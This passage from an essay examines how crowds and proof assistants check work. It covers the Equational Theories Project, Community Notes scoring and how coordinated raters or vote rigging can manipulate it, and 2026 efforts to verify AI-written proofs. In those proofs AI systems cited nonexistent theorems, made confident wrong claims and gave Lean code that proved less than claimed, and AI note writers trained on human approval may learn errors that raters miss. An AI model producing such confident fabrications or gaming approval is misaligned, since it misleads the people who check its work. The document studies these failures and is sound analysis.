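The early progress astonished Tao. By the ninth day the project had settled 99.866% of the questions, largely thanks to Vampire, an automated theorem prover. Unlike the language models behind chatbots, such provers search for proofs by following logical rules. *Quanta Magazine Article (2025-04-30)* (Monticone, 2025) reports that these provers, combined with human insight, produced most of the proofs. The publicly available language models of the time contributed little.

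About 540 questions were open on 14 October 2024, and about 20 remained at the end of the month. By 22 November, contributors had at least a claimed informal proof for every remaining case. Lean did not accept the last proof until 14 April 2025, almost five months later.

The hardest case was showing that law 1729, x = (y ◇ y) ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y), does not imply law 817, x = x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ x)). There is no finite counterexample, so contributors could not write one out as a table for others to check. Instead, they described an infinite operation and proved that it obeyed the first law but broke the second. They combined several earlier techniques and repeatedly revised both the blueprint and the Lean code. Finding and formalising the argument took several months, and the final version has just over 4,000 lines of code written by multiple people.

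Bolan and colleagues report that many of the informal proofs to be translated into Lean contained non-trivial errors. In *Collaboration and Innovation in the Equational Theories Project*, Petracci describes a proof that law 1516 does not imply law 255. Three contributors found errors in the written version when they tried to formalise it, and corrected them. Human readers might have found these errors eventually, but Lean would not accept the proof until someone had filled every gap.

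### How Lean checks a proof

People usually write Lean proofs with tactics, small programs that look for the next steps. Lean translates the result into a long series of elementary deductions in a much simpler language. The kernel, the small part of Lean that does the checking, then confirms that each deduction follows from the accepted rules, axioms and earlier theorems. A faulty tactic can waste time, but the kernel should reject any invalid deductions the tactic produces.

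This protection is limited because users can add their own axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. *The Math Is Haunted* shows that if a user adds the axiom that 2 = 3, Lean accepts a proof of the theorem that 2 = 3. The Equational Theories Project therefore used lean4checker to make sure that proofs relied only on a short list of trusted axioms. The maintainers also banned a tactic whose proofs depend on correct calculations by Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel.

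Lean also sometimes lets programs add items to its store of accepted results without checking them, for efficiency. The project dealt with this weakness by replaying the proofs, which means sending every stored item through the kernel from the beginning.

The kernel could also contain a bug that lets it accept a false statement. Such bugs are rare but have occurred, so the project also ran lean4lean, a separately written version of the checker. A false proof would then have to get past both programs, which is unlikely unless they share a mistake. The two are not completely independent, because lean4lean is written in Lean.

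### What the machine check leaves to people

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. If someone had mistyped the associative law as x ◇ (y ◇ z) = x ◇ (y ◇ z), Lean would have accepted correct proofs about a useless equation. Such a mistake is realistic, since Tao noticed many typing errors after the project renumbered just eleven laws.

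The statements in this project were unusually easy to check. Each law fits on one line, and a simple rule generates the complete list. Almost anyone could compare a line of Lean with the equation it is supposed to represent, and the same few definitions apply to all 22 million questions. The 223-line statement about von Neumann algebras was much harder to check.

Programs outside Lean caused more trouble. A faulty progress report once showed 99.958% of the answers as proved or conjectured, when the true figure was about 95%. About 1.1 million questions were left, rather than the roughly 9,000 the report implied. A contributor also found a bug in the calculations for a side project about finite sets, so its results were less complete than people had thought.

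After the main work was finished, a program for explaining the results produced a contradiction. *Writing the paper* (Tao, 2025) records that contributor Mario Carneiro used the program to derive both that a certain law implies x = y and that it does not. The program had apparently combined a result that holds only for finite sets with one about infinite sets. The Lean proofs could all still be correct, because the mistake arose when the program combined them.

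The same risk applies to the project's main result. Lean checked the 597,582 formalised statements, but ordinary programs used them to work out the other 21 million answers. Contributors discussed writing a single Lean theorem that would cover everything, but had not done so by the December 2025 report. People who rely on the complete set of answers therefore still have to trust code that Lean never verified, although a serious error is unlikely because the programs' reasoning is simple and easy to test.

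Only three maintainers, later four, reviewed definitions, repaired the automatic checks, answered newcomers' questions and helped people who were stuck. Bolan and colleagues compare the maintainers' role to that of senior researchers in a large laboratory, because they needed to understand both the mathematics and the software. Srinivas, one of the maintainers, concluded that "maintenance is a full time job". The small team also missed things in review. For example, contributors developed a theory that already existed in Lean's main library, and noticed too late for a rewrite to be worthwhile.

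Tao first thought that a larger project would need paid staff. Carneiro pointed out that Lean's library had grown larger mainly through volunteers, and Tao agreed that there was no fixed limit on size if the number of maintainers grew too. But the library had years to train contributors as maintainers, whereas this project was receiving huge pull requests by its third day. Moderators no longer had to read every proof because Lean checked them, but the remaining work still fell on a few experts, and most of the coordination work that grows with group size remained.

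### The Busy Beaver project

From 2022 to 2024, the Busy Beaver Challenge used a crowd and a proof assistant to determine how long certain Turing machines can run before stopping. A Turing machine is a very simple model of a computer that follows a short table of instructions. A machine with five internal states and two symbols that starts from a blank tape and eventually stops can run for at most 47,176,870 steps.

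Running a machine can show that it stops, but showing that it never stops requires a proof. Participants therefore analysed about 180 million machines, mostly with programs that automatically recognised many types of endless behaviour. They first verified this work in several programming languages. Bolan and colleagues note that the project turned to Coq, another proof assistant, only late on, whereas the Equational Theories Project required Lean proofs from the start. The final Busy Beaver paper identifies several of its authors only by pseudonyms such as mxdys. Because the proof is machine-checked, readers do not need to know their identities or qualifications.

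Both projects had millions of similar questions that people could tackle separately, and each answer was either right or wrong. Tao looked for these features, along with elementary mathematics and a clear measure of progress. Bolan and colleagues describe the result as a "maximally favorable environment" for collaboration. They expect more difficulty in fields where formalising even a small contribution is hard, such as parts of analysis that depend on thousands of approximate estimates. A legal opinion or strategic plan would be harder still, because no proof assistant can check whether it is sound.

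### How expert were the contributors?

Monticone quotes an article that describes many of the Equational Theories Project's more than 50 participants as amateurs. Bolan and colleagues also report contributions from people without graduate training in mathematics and from mathematicians who had never used a proof assistant. The basic questions required only general familiarity with abstract algebra. However, Carneiro remarked in October 2024 that the project was not combining the work of "highschoolers".

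The report's list of authors supports both descriptions. Of the 34 authors, 27 listed a university, company or other organisation as their affiliation. The other seven called themselves unaffiliated, but they were not all laypeople. One was Nicholas Carlini, a prominent researcher in computer security and AI, who generated 54,000 proofs within the first few days. The list leaves out participants who did too little to become authors, and they may have been less expert.

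Some contributors relied on programming skill instead of mathematical training. Amir Livne Bar-on saw Tao's announcement a few hours after it appeared and treated listing all the laws as a programming puzzle. Vlad Tsyrklevich, who was new to Lean, ran large computer searches and later helped analyse the results. They did not need to be experts in algebra, because Lean would reject their mistakes, but most people could not have done this work.

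People with less training could still follow the project. A software developer with no higher education in mathematics found it "surprisingly addictive" and graphed the remaining claims. Such followers could see the number of remaining claims falling, but they were not checking proofs. The project therefore shows that skilled strangers can produce reliable mathematics together when a machine checks their work, but it gives much less evidence about what lay checkers could do without a machine.

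## Public fact-checking and rating systems, and attempts to game them

Public fact-checking depends on people's judgement because no proof assistant can check a news story. Ordinary users now do much of this work on social media, and some of them want a particular verdict regardless of the facts.

### Judging news headlines

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested whether lay crowds could match professional fact-checkers on 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for fact-checking. Three professionals researched every article. 1,128 Mechanical Turk workers each rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines, and half the workers also saw the publisher's name. The researchers then averaged the ratings of small, politically balanced groups.

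The professionals' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. The average rating of eight lay people who saw the publisher's name correlated with the professionals' average at 0.58, which was not significantly lower. With 22 lay people, the correlation was 0.66.

This comparison makes the crowd look better than it is, because the average of three professionals' ratings is more reliable than any one professional's. If all professionals are equally good, a fourth one's ratings would have a correlation of about 0.72 with that average. The crowd of 22 therefore came close to matching one professional, without reading the articles or doing any research.

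The crowd was less impressive at classifying articles as true or not true. Classifications based on the ratings of 26 people were right about 83% of the time when all three professionals agreed, and 74% of the time when they did not. The professionals were unanimous on only 49% of the articles, so the correct answer was in doubt for the rest.

Headlines are also easier to judge than most hard AI outputs. Allen and colleagues point out that a crowd's success depends on which claims it sees. Almost anyone can tell that the Earth is not a cube, but few people know whether the Pacific's maximum depth is 34,000 or 36,000 feet. A false headline often clashes with what readers already know about politics or everyday life, whereas a false step in a proof may look just like a true one. Political balance helps a crowd judge headlines because Democrats and Republicans tend to err in opposite directions,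 so their mistakes cancel out, but lay people have no similar reason to make opposing mistakes about a proof.

### How Community Notes scores a note

The largest public fact-checking crowd is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), which began in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An early version approved a note if 84% of its ratings were favourable, which left it open to manipulation by any group that voted together. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the replacement, which relies on agreement between people who usually disagree.

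The program counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. It then models the rating that user u gives to note n as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the general level of ratings across the whole system.
- iᵤ is how generous this rater is compared with others.
- iₙ is how helpful people find the note after allowing for everything else in the formula.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, as positions on a single line with zero in the middle. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

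The program chooses the values that best fit all the ratings on the platform. People who tend to like the same notes therefore end up on the same side, even though the program is given no information about anyone's politics. X shows a note to everyone if iₙ is at least 0.40, fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further tests.

For example, suppose μ is 0.17 (about its real value), all raters are equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and every rater's viewpoint is either −1 or +1. Two notes each get eight helpful ratings and two unhelpful ones.

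| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from the −1 side | 8 helpful | 4 helpful, 1 unhelpful |
| Ratings from the +1 side | 2 unhelpful | 4 helpful, 1 unhelpful |
| Average rating on each side | 1 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
| Viewpoint of the note, fₙ | −0.5 | 0 |
| Helpfulness of the note, iₙ | 0.33 | 0.63 |

A majority vote would treat the notes identically. The formula attributes most of Note A's support to the note's viewpoint, and the note's own term is below 0.40. It attributes none of Note B's support to viewpoint, so all of that support counts towards the note's own term. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) gives the same explanation of why support from both sides raises a note's score.

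The real program is stricter than this example because it also pulls the score of any note with few ratings towards zero. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that this is like adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. With ten real ratings, Note B's score would fall from 0.63 to 0.33, and X would not show it. The note would need about 16 ratings in the same proportions to appear on X.

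This scoring can correct for political bias, but not for a mistake that both sides make. If a wrong proof convinces people of every viewpoint equally, the proof's own term will be high and the formula will treat the shared error as consensus. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), each of X's newer scoring models still represents viewpoint with a single number. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content policies, warns in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that a single dimension cannot describe a society divided by religion, language and caste as well as politics. It fears that misleading notes could appear because they satisfy the majority groups.

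### Accuracy, coverage and delay

Laprevotte cites a 2024 study in which medical professionals judged 98% of Community Notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) points out that notes frequently rely on the work of professional fact-checkers, so part of this accuracy is due to experts. Volunteers can link to a published fact-check when they write a note about a vaccine rumour, but they would not have one for a new AI proof.

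The system leaves most misleading posts uncorrected. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 19,042 posts that people had asked Grok, X's AI model, to check. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok rated false and 1.6% of those it rated true. If Grok's verdicts were right, the crowd was much more likely to flag false posts than true ones, but it still missed about 93% of the false ones. These omissions can do harm because, as Allen and colleagues note, readers may assume that a post without a warning has passed a check.

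X showed 91,670 (10.7%) of the 857,256 notes that volunteers and AI programs wrote between November 2025 and August 2026. Many of the rest have too few ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met every requirement of the main scoring model except the 0.40 threshold. About a third of them would have passed if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. Most of those notes got no ratings after their first three days.

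The shortage of ratings is growing. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of notes rose by 59% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. This implies that total ratings rose by only about 3%. Crowds that check AI outputs will face the same problem if the outputs multiply faster than the people willing to check them.

Collecting ratings also takes time. In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), the median time was 6.2 hours from writing a note to its approval, and 15.3 hours from a post to its first approved note. Laprevotte cites studies that found notes usually appear after about 80% of the activity around a post is over. Such a delay would matter less for a proof than for a rumour, but it could be serious for software that a company wants to release the same day.

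### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that write Community Notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed the division of labour that X follows, in which both AI and people write notes but only people rate them. Community Notes has thus become a large public test of how well lay people judge AI output, though only on short claims with sources attached.

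AI programs soon wrote a large share of the notes. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while using only 22% of the ratings, according to company figures in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). The news site Indicator reported in 2026 that eight AI accounts were writing half of the notes, and argued that power over the system was passing to the few people who run those accounts.

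Studies disagree about whether raters prefer AI notes. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. But *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test of one AI writer, found that X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. Raters, however, actively rejected 1.1% of the AI notes and 4.1% of the human ones. The AI writer submitted its notes later, so they got fewer ratings, which probably lowered the share that X showed.

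None of these figures measures accuracy. The company trained its AI note writer on what people had found helpful, and a second model blocks drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. If raters reward accuracy, good sourcing and clarity, this process selects for notes with those qualities, but it also selects for errors that raters consistently miss, a danger Wen and colleagues demonstrated with models trained on human approval. To measure how often this happens, someone would have to check a random sample of approved AI notes against the evidence, without relying on the raters' verdicts.

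### Coordinated raters

A group can try to get a bad note approved or a good one blocked. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published scoring program on simulated ratings. They had decided in advance which notes were truly helpful, so they could count both kinds of error.

When every simulated rater rated every note, the program left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it left 30–40% unpublished, although all the raters were honest and unpolarised. When about 20% of raters deliberately marked down helpful notes from one side, the program published almost none of the notes they targeted, while other notes were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters could be enough to suppress the targeted notes.

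The program includes a reputation filter that excludes raters whose ratings match the final verdicts less than two-thirds of the time. It excluded most bad raters when there were few of them. But when about 12% of all simulated raters marked down every helpful note, their ratings changed the final verdicts. The filter then stopped excluding them, and every note the program published was unhelpful. Real raters are less predictable than simulated ones, so these percentages are rough guides. The weakness will affect any system that scores people by their agreement with the crowd.

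In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) studied the danger that a group could fake agreement across viewpoints on X's Community Notes. They tested the system's core formula on real ratings without touching the live system. Among notes that scored below the median, fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have pushed up to 10.7% above the threshold for display. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes, and before they published the results, X introduced a defence that calculates a second score from ratings it requested from a sample of contributors. X now withholds a note if the two scores differ too much.

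Making it harder for attackers to block content can make it easier for them to get content published. Laprevotte proposes that X also publish any note whose ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes it published earlier. In tests on past data, this change added 35,945 notes and cut the share of targeted notes that one established account could suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%. However, it raised the share that five accounts could get published from 4.0% to 17.7%. A crowd that checks AI outputs faces the same tradeoff between saboteurs blocking correct work and saboteurs approving faulty work. Approving faulty work is usually worse if people will act on the output without checking it again.

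### Rankings of AI models

Crowds also rank AI models, and companies have a commercial interest in the result. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one, and the site combines their votes into a ranking. Two studies from January 2025 found that a small number of votes could change the ranking.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that about a thousand votes could promote or demote a chosen model in a simulated copy of Chatbot Arena with no protection against bots. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that hundreds of new votes could be enough in tests on about 1.7 million recorded votes. That is less than 0.1% of the total, but it can matter because the votes are spread over more than 190 models.

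In the first study, researchers worked with the site's developers on defences, including logins and tests to exclude bots, and calculated that these made manipulation much more expensive. In the second, researchers also tried several defences and concluded that the problem needed further work. Both studies used simulations or old votes, so they do not show that anyone had manipulated the public ranking. Even without manipulation, a ranking of this kind records only which answers people preferred.

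### Crowds that may not be human

A crowd can also fail because its members pass the work to AI. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. The sample was small, and people are more tempted to use AI to write a summary than to choose between two options. But the study took place in the first year after ChatGPT's release, and models have since become far better.

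Researchers used to catch bots and careless participants with attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. Organisers can no longer assume that sensible answers come from a person.

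When crowd members secretly use AI to check claims, the AI may be more accurate than they are, so average accuracy does not always fall. The greater problem is that the organisers are paying for independent judgments, and people who consult the same model will share its mistakes. The organisers also get poor value, since they could have asked the model directly.

### The cost of keeping out fake accounts

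In 2002, the computer scientist John Douceur named the Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many. He argued that a system can almost never prevent this without a central authority to vouch for identities. The Shredder Challenge showed how a few accounts could wreck shared work, and fake accounts can also swing a secret vote.

How many it takes depends on how well the honest members can judge. Suppose that each honest checker is right with probability p, and that a share s of all the votes comes from fake accounts that always choose the wrong answer. In a large crowd, the majority is wrong if

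s > 1 − 1/(2p)

If honest checkers are right 90% of the time, an attacker needs more than 44% of the votes to flip a majority vote. If they are right 60% of the time, 17% is enough, or about one fake account for every five honest people. At 55%, the attacker needs about 9%. Crowds are therefore easiest to manipulate on hard outputs, which is also where Condorcet's theorem gives the strongest reason to use a large crowd.

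Identity checks make each account more expensive. Contributors to Community Notes need a verified phone number, which Selvam and colleagues estimate costs an attacker about $3 a month. At that price, an attacker could fake agreement on one vulnerable note for about $30, if X's other safeguards did not stop it. Stricter checks would raise the price, but they would also exclude honest people who lack the right documents or need to stay anonymous. The Oversight Board considers anonymity important enough to advise Meta against introducing its version of Community Notes in repressive countries until the company can protect contributors' privacy. Identity checks also don't show whether a verified person is copying answers from an AI model.

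Tests that distinguish people from bots add work to every vote. Selvam and colleagues warn that these tests may put off honest volunteers, and ratings are already scarce. As AI improves, a test that stops most bots will probably also stop more people.

Reputation systems make an attacker spend time building a good record, but they also reduce the influence of honest newcomers. If the record measures agreement with earlier verdicts, someone who correctly spots a flaw that everyone else missed can lose reputation. Organisers can avoid this by testing people on outputs that the organisers already know to be right or wrong. However, those tests will mostly be easier than the outputs the crowd is needed for, and a patient attacker can answer them honestly.

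Random selection is the strongest of these defences, because an attacker cannot choose where to vote. Suppose there are 10,000 honest accounts and 500 fake ones. If anyone can vote on any output, all 500 fake accounts can vote on one that only 25 honest people have examined. If the organisers draw 25 accounts at random, the chance that most of them are fake is less than one in a billion. Selvam and colleagues calculate that letting only a random 1% of contributors rate each note would multiply the number of accounts an attacker needs by 100, raising the cost in their example from about $30 to about $3,000.

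However, random selection gives up one of the main benefits of an open crowd: people with relevant knowledge can come forward. A random panel would almost certainly have included none of the specialists who found the flaws in Deolalikar's proof. X compromises by letting everyone rate and using the random sample only as a check. That works if an ordinary contributor can recognise a bad note, but the sample may be unable to judge an advanced proof at all. For such a proof, organisers would do better to let anyone report an error and have a randomly chosen group of qualified people examine each report.

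## Public checking of AI mathematics in 2026

In 2026, AI systems began producing advanced proofs faster than specialists could read them, and much of the checking took place in public. The table compares three cases. First Proof, a series that tests AI on research mathematics, appears twice because its organisers replaced an open discussion with specialist referees after the first round.

| | Who checked | What they checked | Time taken | Errors that got through at first |
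|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, February | Professionals and amateurs online | Written proofs for ten problems | Days for some proofs, weeks for others | A wrong proof that OpenAI thought was probably right |
| First Proof, June | 30 specialists | 39 written proofs | Two days of joint review | None known |
| OpenAI's manuscripts, October | Interested mathematicians, plus Lean for fewer than half | 722 papers | Unfinished after five weeks | Three faulty papers, and Lean code that did not prove the paper's main claim |
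| Riemann hypothesis, November | Several proof-checking programs, which dozens of volunteers helped to run | One short statement and 17 million lines of Lean | About a day | None known |

### An open discussion of confident proofs

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions from mathematicians' own unpublished research. They posted the questions in early February with encrypted answers, each about five pages or less, and invited anyone to try the questions with AI before they released the answers about a week later. They set no grading scheme and warned that a human expert would have to assess each attempt, because a question can have several correct proofs.

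In the organisers' own tests, AI models wrote confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Professionals and amateurs posted many more attempts and discussed them on forums and social media. The magazine described most of these attempts as "very convincing nonsense". Experts began to question several credible-looking ones almost as soon as the organisers released the answers. Readers could then compare each attempt with a correct proof, which they can't do when an AI is the first to solve a problem.

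OpenAI posted its attempts on 14 February, and its chief scientist said that six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lowered the number to five, because the organisers' commentary and further analysis by the community had changed the company's mind about problem 2. OpenAI had received expert feedback during the work, so the mistaken confidence did not come from a crowd of non-experts.

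Some proofs took longer to judge. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported in March that Google's system seemed to have solved six problems, but experts still disagreed about one of the proofs. It also described groups of amateurs and professionals who had built networks of AI models that looked for each other's mistakes. These groups solved only one problem beyond the two that public models had already solved. The organisers did not grade the attempts, so nobody can say how often the public discussion accepted wrong proofs or raised false alarms.

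According to the same article, the errors were hard to spot because the models cited published results as if they were stronger than they are, or made a crucial mistake inside a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said that no human who knew what all the words meant would make such mistakes.

### What the specialist referees found

For the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues brought 30 specialists to Harvard for two days to grade 39 solutions from four AI systems (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Each solution was at most 12 pages and went to two or three referees, who did not know which system had written it. Referees could ask each other to clarify the mathematics but had to reach their own verdicts.

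The editors judged five of the 39 solutions essentially flawless. Another 12 needed minor revisions, meaning any errors were so easy to fix that nobody would need to check the corrections. The other 22 failed by this standard. Three of them needed major revisions, and the editors rejected 19.

The referees' comments give a rough idea of which failures a lay crowd might have caught. At least five of the rejected solutions included a statement that they were incomplete, so a careful reader with no mathematical training could have rejected them. Rejecting those five would still have left 34 solutions, 17 of which failed.

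Some other faults were easy to confirm once someone had pointed them out. One attempt at a geometry problem relied on a theorem that it attributed to a specific proposition in an earlier paper, but the paper contains no such theorem. The invented theorem was essentially the one that the system had to prove. Anyone could check the paper, although recognising the same theorem in different words takes some training. Another attempt at that problem started from two false inequalities. Doubling the size of the shapes they describe multiplies the left side of each inequality by 16 and the right side by 32, so neither can hold at every size. A specialist thought of this objection, though many people could follow it.

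A flawed solution to a problem about random processes was harder to check. It cited a result as true everywhere, but the result is true only almost everywhere, which allows exceptions with zero probability. Abouzaid and colleagues comment that the error "would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate". A lay checker comparing the solution with the cited source might notice that the word "almost" was missing, but would have no reason to think the whole proof depended on it.

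Counting bad citations would not have been a reliable test either, because several solutions that passed also had missing or incorrect references. A crowd that rejected them would have discarded a lot of correct mathematics.

The AI systems often explained routine steps in detail and skimmed over the hardest ones, for example by saying that a key claim followed from "standard arguments". This makes it risky to divide the steps evenly among checkers. In a 200-step proof written this way, 199 people might correctly report that their step is fine, while the person with the crucial step sees only a vague sentence and a reference. That person's objection alone would have to be enough to withhold approval.

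Thirty referees working for two days is 60 days of specialist labour, or about a day and a half per solution. This was fast compared with peer review of a typical proof, which takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. Lauren Williams, another organiser, told the magazine that grading AI solutions was a "painful, thankless task". Harvard FAS reports that Abouzaid considered the difficulty of checking to be one of the round's main findings.

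By October the AI systems had improved considerably. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system in the third round solved nine of the ten problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for a total of $36. The organisers still needed 30 expert reviewers for two days. They introduced negative scores for wrong answers to encourage systems to leave blank the problems they could not solve.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

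OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was far too large for this kind of review. It consisted of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and the construction that two others depended on. By 10 October, 14 more papers had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

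Papers that depend on each other are hard to judge separately. One 62-page manuscript concerns a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether any algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on new results in two other papers from the same release. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being correct, the whole argument would have about an 86% chance of being correct. A group that checked only the 62-page paper would leave part of the proof unchecked.

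Reading the papers was slow, and sometimes hardly possible. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee writes that some long technical papers can take years to review. A senior colleague of hers found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. Lee also asked ChatGPT about the release and got the reply that at least one of the high-profile results was "a serious hallucination". Lay checkers would be tempted to ask a chatbot too, and would then all repeat any mistakes it made.

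At First Proof's rate of a day and a half per solution, specialists would need around 600 working days to referee the roughly 400 manuscripts that came without any Lean code. This is a rough minimum, because some papers in the release are much longer than a First Proof solution, including one of 199 pages.

### Lean code that proves something else

Lean could take over much of the checking for the other manuscripts. Leech and colleagues report that 42% had a complete Lean certificate four days after the release. In November, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, put the share with at least some Lean code at around 45%. The post sets out four questions to ask before trusting such code, particularly if an AI wrote it:

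1. Does the formal statement match the claim in the paper?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that exact statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

Five weeks after OpenAI's release, nobody had systematically answered these questions for many of its results, although the post's author had no reason to expect failures.

The first question can be hard to answer even for a one-line statement. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is at least 3. The post gives a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but nobody could prove it, so mistakes that make a theorem false are fairly harmless. It is more dangerous to make a theorem easier to prove by mistake, because Lean may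 then accept a trivial theorem, as it did in the example about gases.

OpenAI's release had a similar mismatch. The post reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. Manuscript 194 claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and the post's author suspects that the company published before some of the formalisations were complete. Still, a reader who knew only that a paper came with working Lean code could easily have concluded that Lean had verified its main result.

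Smaller releases can have this kind of mismatch too. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website checked its own 26 Lean files using the same four questions. Six checking programs accepted every file, but two files did not compile under the latest version of Lean, and the site overstated what the files proved in 13 statements.

How hard a statement is to check depends largely on whether Mathlib, Lean's main library, already contains the definitions it needs, because human experts have checked those. The 199-page paper in OpenAI's release proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The formal statement of this result takes only nine lines because Mathlib already defines the function. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, took more than 10,000 lines of additional code.

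Definitions can go unchecked even in celebrated results. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most unusual groups in the list. The best evidence for the definitions is that the proof works. An incorrect definition would probably leave a group off the list, making the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

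Kallel and El Louadi said the right specialist could read one disputed statement from August in an afternoon. At that rate, reading the statements of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release would take about 145 working days and require specialists in most areas of mathematics. Lay checkers could help find the relevant files and definitions, but few could decide whether a formal definition matches the standard one.

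Authors can do some of this work themselves. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own results in Lean. Authors are also well placed to confirm that a formal statement matches what they meant. But *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warns that a rushed attempt to formalise everything could do lasting damage. One likely danger is that later work would build on definitions that nobody had checked.

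### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Nobody could check it by reading, and Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that volunteers counted 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no explanatory comments. The Lean and Mathlib communities nevertheless certified the proof the next day, after answering all four of the blog's questions.

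The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted it. In ordinary notation it says:

If ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It is zero at every negative even number, so the hypothesis must exclude those points. Many people could compare this statement of the hypothesis with a textbook, but it takes a specialist to confirm that Mathlib's definition of ζ describes the same function. Because the definition already existed, Alpöge and Claude also had no opportunity to write a more convenient version of the hypothesis.

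Compiling the code required powerful computers. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine an earlier formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had 13 million lines, the author's machine ran out of memory. The author declined to vouch for anything until the company provided access to a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof, and they all produced the same exported proof, a file that records every deduction in a form other programs can check.

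Code can compile without proving the intended theorem, since in such a large library a theorem with the right name might rely on an altered definition. Volunteers therefore put the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that this statement was the same as that of Alpöge's theorem.

The volunteers checked the proof with several checkers besides Lean's own. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. All the checkers could work from an export of the proof that contains no code to run, so malicious instructions hidden in the original files could not interfere. One checker accepted the whole export in about 28 minutes and another in just over three. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof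 that they can't accept a false proof.

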